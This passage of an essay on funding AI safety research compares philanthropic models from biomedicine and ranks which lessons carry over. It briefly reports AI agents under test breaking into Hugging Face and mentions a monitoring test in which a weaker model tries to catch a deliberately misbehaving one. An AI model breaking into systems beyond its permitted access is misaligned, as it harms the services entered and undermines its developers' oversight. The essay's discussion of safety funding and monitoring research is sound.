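In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, then took over. That December it announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Some of the grantees study the systems of the companies that now manage the fund through the Forum.

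The US National Science Foundation (NSF) kept its donors much further from the decisions. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the programme. The donors could observe the review and read unattributed comments, but the NSF made the awards, and the donors' employees could not take part in any proposal. The first awards totalled $10.9 million, and the programme's last deadline was in January 2024.

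### Fast charitable money

In 1998 Wellcome could steady the public genome project within days because reviewers had already assessed the Sanger Centre's bid. Some AI safety donors now move almost as quickly without that preparation. Coefficient Giving first discussed an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days before approving $10 million for it, according to the funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

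This money has not made the Alignment Project more stable, and may have made it harder for the government to keep the people who ran it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* offers pay well above the norm at universities and non-profits. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has noted that government AI safety institutes in Britain and the US struggle to retain staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Irving and his colleagues might have left anyway, since they wanted to work on a larger scale than the institute offered. They may also achieve more outside government. But a charity that wants a public programme to last has to avoid hiring away its staff, directly or through a grantee.

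A charity could follow Wellcome more closely by paying for good proposals that a public fund has already reviewed. The Alignment Project turned down about 40 of its shortlisted applicants. A donor with access to the reviews could fund the best of these applicants within weeks, without setting up a new organisation.

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* goes further and urges foundations to set up and fund an international AI body while governments are still discussing one. The Gates Foundation gained a year or two by starting Avahan this way. But India already had an HIV programme that could absorb Avahan, whereas governments have not agreed what an international AI body should do.

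### Rules for releasing results

The Bermuda Principles worked partly because two funders paid for most of the sequencing. AI safety funding is almost as concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough estimates for 2026 that add up to about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient and two or three other donors could therefore set common rules for most charitable grants, but the Alignment Project is too small to do so alone.

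Grant rules for AI safety research could require researchers to publish their methods, code and failed experiments by a fixed date, and forbid funders from blocking embarrassing findings. If failed experiments go unpublished, other teams may waste months repeating them. The Gr-ADI antibiotic consortium is a useful model, because its grantees share their work with each other early and release it more widely later.

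Grant conditions would not cover research that AI companies pay for and keep to themselves. The Human Genome Project faced a similar problem with the company Celera, but public laboratories could sequence the same DNA. Outside researchers can't repeat an experiment on a company's unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

### Payment on delivery

The donors to the pneumococcal scheme could describe the vaccine they wanted in a few pages. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, thinks donors could do the same for hardware that checks how people use AI chips. Through an advance market commitment, donors could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers could test whether a device worked before anyone paid for it.

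Delaney is pessimistic about writing such a specification for alignment. Competitors might satisfy the wording of a prize without solving the problem. They would also have a reason to hide useful results from each other until somebody won, which would undercut rules on early release.

*Pulling on AI safety with money* is more hopeful. It proposes spending a few million dollars to define worthwhile outcomes, then offering billions for achieving them. A reader objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI systems may already be able to work on the few that do. The author suggested paying for mathematical proofs that a system has certain safety properties, and using trusted judges where exact criteria are impossible. But the essay describes an XPRIZE contest in which the judges withheld the grand prize from teams that had met the published criteria, so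 competitors have some reason to distrust judges.

The reader's second point also makes it hard to set the size of a prize. If AI makes a piece of research ten times cheaper within a year, a prize that was barely large enough at the start will be far too large by the end. The pneumococcal contract could fix a price for ten years because the cost of making vaccines changes much more slowly.

Delaney also argues that a donor whose investments are growing quickly would do better to pay later. Paying later helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the competitors do. If both can double their money in a year, competitors will value a promise of $2 million next year at only $1 million today.

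### A non-profit with a portfolio

Resolution is the closest thing AI safety has to the product development partnerships. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several approaches under research directors who have a good deal of freedom. Its founders accept that every approach could fail. They want the approaches in one organization so that a partial success in one can fill a gap in another, and so that the teams can share the cost of security.

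A portfolio needs good tests as well as many attempts. Medicines for Malaria Venture can drop a drug that fails a trial, but Resolution will find it harder to tell which methods have failed. Suppose it tries ten methods, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But if every method that works passes its tests, and so do 20 per cent of those that don't, then 28 per cent of methods will pass (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), and only about 36 per cent of those will work. If only 2.5 per cent of the bad methods passed, about 82 per cent of the methods that passed would work.

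$52 million of Resolution's grant depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. These conditions may be sensible while good tests are lacking, but they give Resolution less reason to stop weak projects than conditions tied to results would.

Resolution also needs AI companies to use what it discovers. Its founders write that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has changed how companies build their most advanced systems. As in drug partnerships, Resolution's donors could ask companies to agree to terms in advance, such as a promise to test any method that meets agreed standards.

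### A pooled fund with seats for different groups

Several proposals would give AI a larger international fund or research body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by scholars who have looked for models in international health partnerships, arms control treaties and CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests AI development funds, run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in poorer countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes that the EU, its member states and companies spend €30–35 billion over three years, roughly a thousand times the Alignment Project's budget, on a joint European laboratory. The laboratory would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computing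 power, so its board would have some of the same commercial interests as an AI company.

Dividing the board seats would be harder than at Gavi, where the recipient governments order the vaccines and pay part of the cost. Nearly everyone stands to gain from safer AI, so it isn't obvious who should represent the beneficiaries. The companies' seats matter most, because if each of the Alignment Project's 16 backers had one vote and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the four technology companies could block a decision with two allies, perhaps venture investors. A board modelled on Gavi's would give the technology companies one or two seats and make them withdraw from discussions of research on their own systems.

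### A cap on any donor's share

Under DNDi's 25 per cent limit, Resolution would have needed $480 million from other donors before it could accept Coefficient's $160 million. It would have had to start much smaller or not start at all. Smaller organisations can find several donors more easily. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the safety non-profit's supporters.

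Several donors can still depend on the same source of wealth. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and employees hold shares in Anthropic. TNW cites an estimate that these donors' charitable assets are worth about $370 billion, which would provide $37 billion a year if they gave away a tenth annually. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the money for checking AI companies' work. Five such donors could each provide 20 per cent of a budget without breaking DNDi's rule, but all five might have to cut their giving at once.

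A better rule for AI would limit the combined funding from donors whose wealth comes from the companies under study. In the Alignment Project, for example, OpenAI supplies less than a quarter of the £27 million, but Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government. If the £27 million includes those credits, the two companies supply up to 39 per cent of it, before counting Microsoft and Anthropic.

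### Handing work over to governments

Berger sees philanthropy as paying for public goods until regulators are ready. Investigating accidents is a good candidate for eventual transfer to regulators, because a government inspector with legal powers would not need a company's invitation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, including the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient funds. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

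Avahan's handover worked because India had promised more money for HIV and mostly kept the same local groups. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, Britain's institute has £100 million secured until 2030, while its American counterpart faces uncertain funding. Governments would also have to keep specialists whom AI companies and well-funded non-profits want to hire.

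The AI Safety Fund shows what can happen without a transition plan. Its founders chose an independent administrator, but when that administrator closed, the companies' association took over. Donors could guard against this by naming a public or independent successor in the original agreement.

### Where the comparison with biomedicine fails

Biomedical funders can usually define success, even when they can't achieve it. Laboratories can count polio cases, for example. AI safety is harder to measure because a system may behave well in every test and still do harm in a situation nobody tested. Schmidt Sciences is still funding research into how to measure misalignment reliably, so funders can't yet write an agreed measure into a grant. They can use narrower measures, such as Delaney's suggestion of training a powerful model to misbehave and then checking how often a weaker model catches it.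 This kind of test is worth funding because it shows whether a safeguard can detect faults that researchers thought of, but it falls well short of proving that a system is safe. The India Alliance shows that co-funding can last without an agreed measure of success.

AI companies have more control over independent research than drug companies had at UK Biobank, where companies paid for data that a charity held. AI companies fund the research, build the systems and decide who may study them. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders often can't do work that depends on its most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. Resolution expects companies to refuse access to groups with weak security. Companies may also steer research by offering their own products as funding. For instance, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's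 service.

Much useful research doesn't need a company's permission. Researchers can study models that anyone may download, and OpenAI sees theory as an area where companies often have no advantage. For research that does need permission, a government could negotiate access on behalf of independent researchers. The UK institute already has priority access to leading models, which makes it a more valuable partner than its budget suggests. The partners would need to agree on access before a project starts, because otherwise a company could withdraw it when the results look bad.

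A genome sequence did little to help anyone cause harm, whereas some safety research could help people build or misuse powerful AI. One Alignment Project grant funds research at Stanford on making AI training more predictable. The project will also examine whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance, which would help anyone trying to build a more powerful system. Research on defending computer networks can also help attackers, so Resolution plans to publish openly only after checking for dangerous uses. Funders could appoint independent reviewers to make these decisions by a deadline, with the option of sharing sensitive results with approved researchers. Restricted sharing can fail, as it did at UK Biobank, so the most dangerous results may have to stay secret. Most theoretical work and many safety tests could still be published.

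Governments also compete over AI far more than they did over malaria. An advance in AI can strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, so a government may not want to share research that helps a rival. COVAX showed that governments put their own citizens first even when paying into a common fund. Scientists from China and the West have nevertheless agreed that AI safety is a global public good and called for an international body of safety authorities, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They can't commit their governments, but smaller groups of countries can start cooperating without waiting for the US and China. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million for work on what other countries could do, including serving as neutral parties that check whether rivals are keeping an agreement. Research on how to check compliance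 is probably the easiest to share, since an agreement is of little use to either side unless both trust the method.

Finally, AI is changing much faster than the usual funding cycle. The NSF's larger grants could last four years, so a team that applied in May 2023 might still be following its original plan in 2027, when its methods could be badly out of date. Resolution's founders think AI systems became good enough to run experiments automatically only after late 2025, and AI has since disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even the Alignment Project took more than five months after its application deadline to announce the winners, although it had planned to decide in about two.

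Shorter grants alone would not solve this problem, because good researchers want some security and new organisations take time to hire. Funders can commit to an organisation for several years while letting it change its research plans. Coefficient is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, $68 million over three. The Sanger Institute's planned three-year budget, reviewed annually, would similarly combine security and flexibility.

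### Which lessons survive best

The order below reflects how much of each lesson survives these objections, and is a matter of judgement.

1. Rules for releasing results survive best. Funders can adopt them cheaply and before anyone knows which research will succeed, provided they agree on exceptions for dangerous findings.
2. The case for a non-profit with a portfolio may be even stronger than in medicine, because there is less agreement about which approach will work. It comes second because its success depends on better tests and on companies adopting its methods.
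3. Fast charitable money is already available, but donors have yet to show that it can strengthen a public programme. Paying for proposals the Alignment Project could not fund would be an inexpensive way to find out.
4. A cap makes sense for organisations that investigate AI companies, if it covers all donors with wealth from those companies. For theoretical research, the lost money would probably do more harm than the dependence.
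5. Payment on delivery suits devices and some mathematical proofs, which are a small part of the field.
6. A pooled fund with seats for different groups could work among friendly countries. It would take years to negotiate on a global scale, and the two countries that matter most have the least reason to give up control.
7. Planned transfer to governments comes last for now. Staff have been moving from a public institute to a charity-funded one, and a government that can't keep its present specialists is not ready to take on more work.
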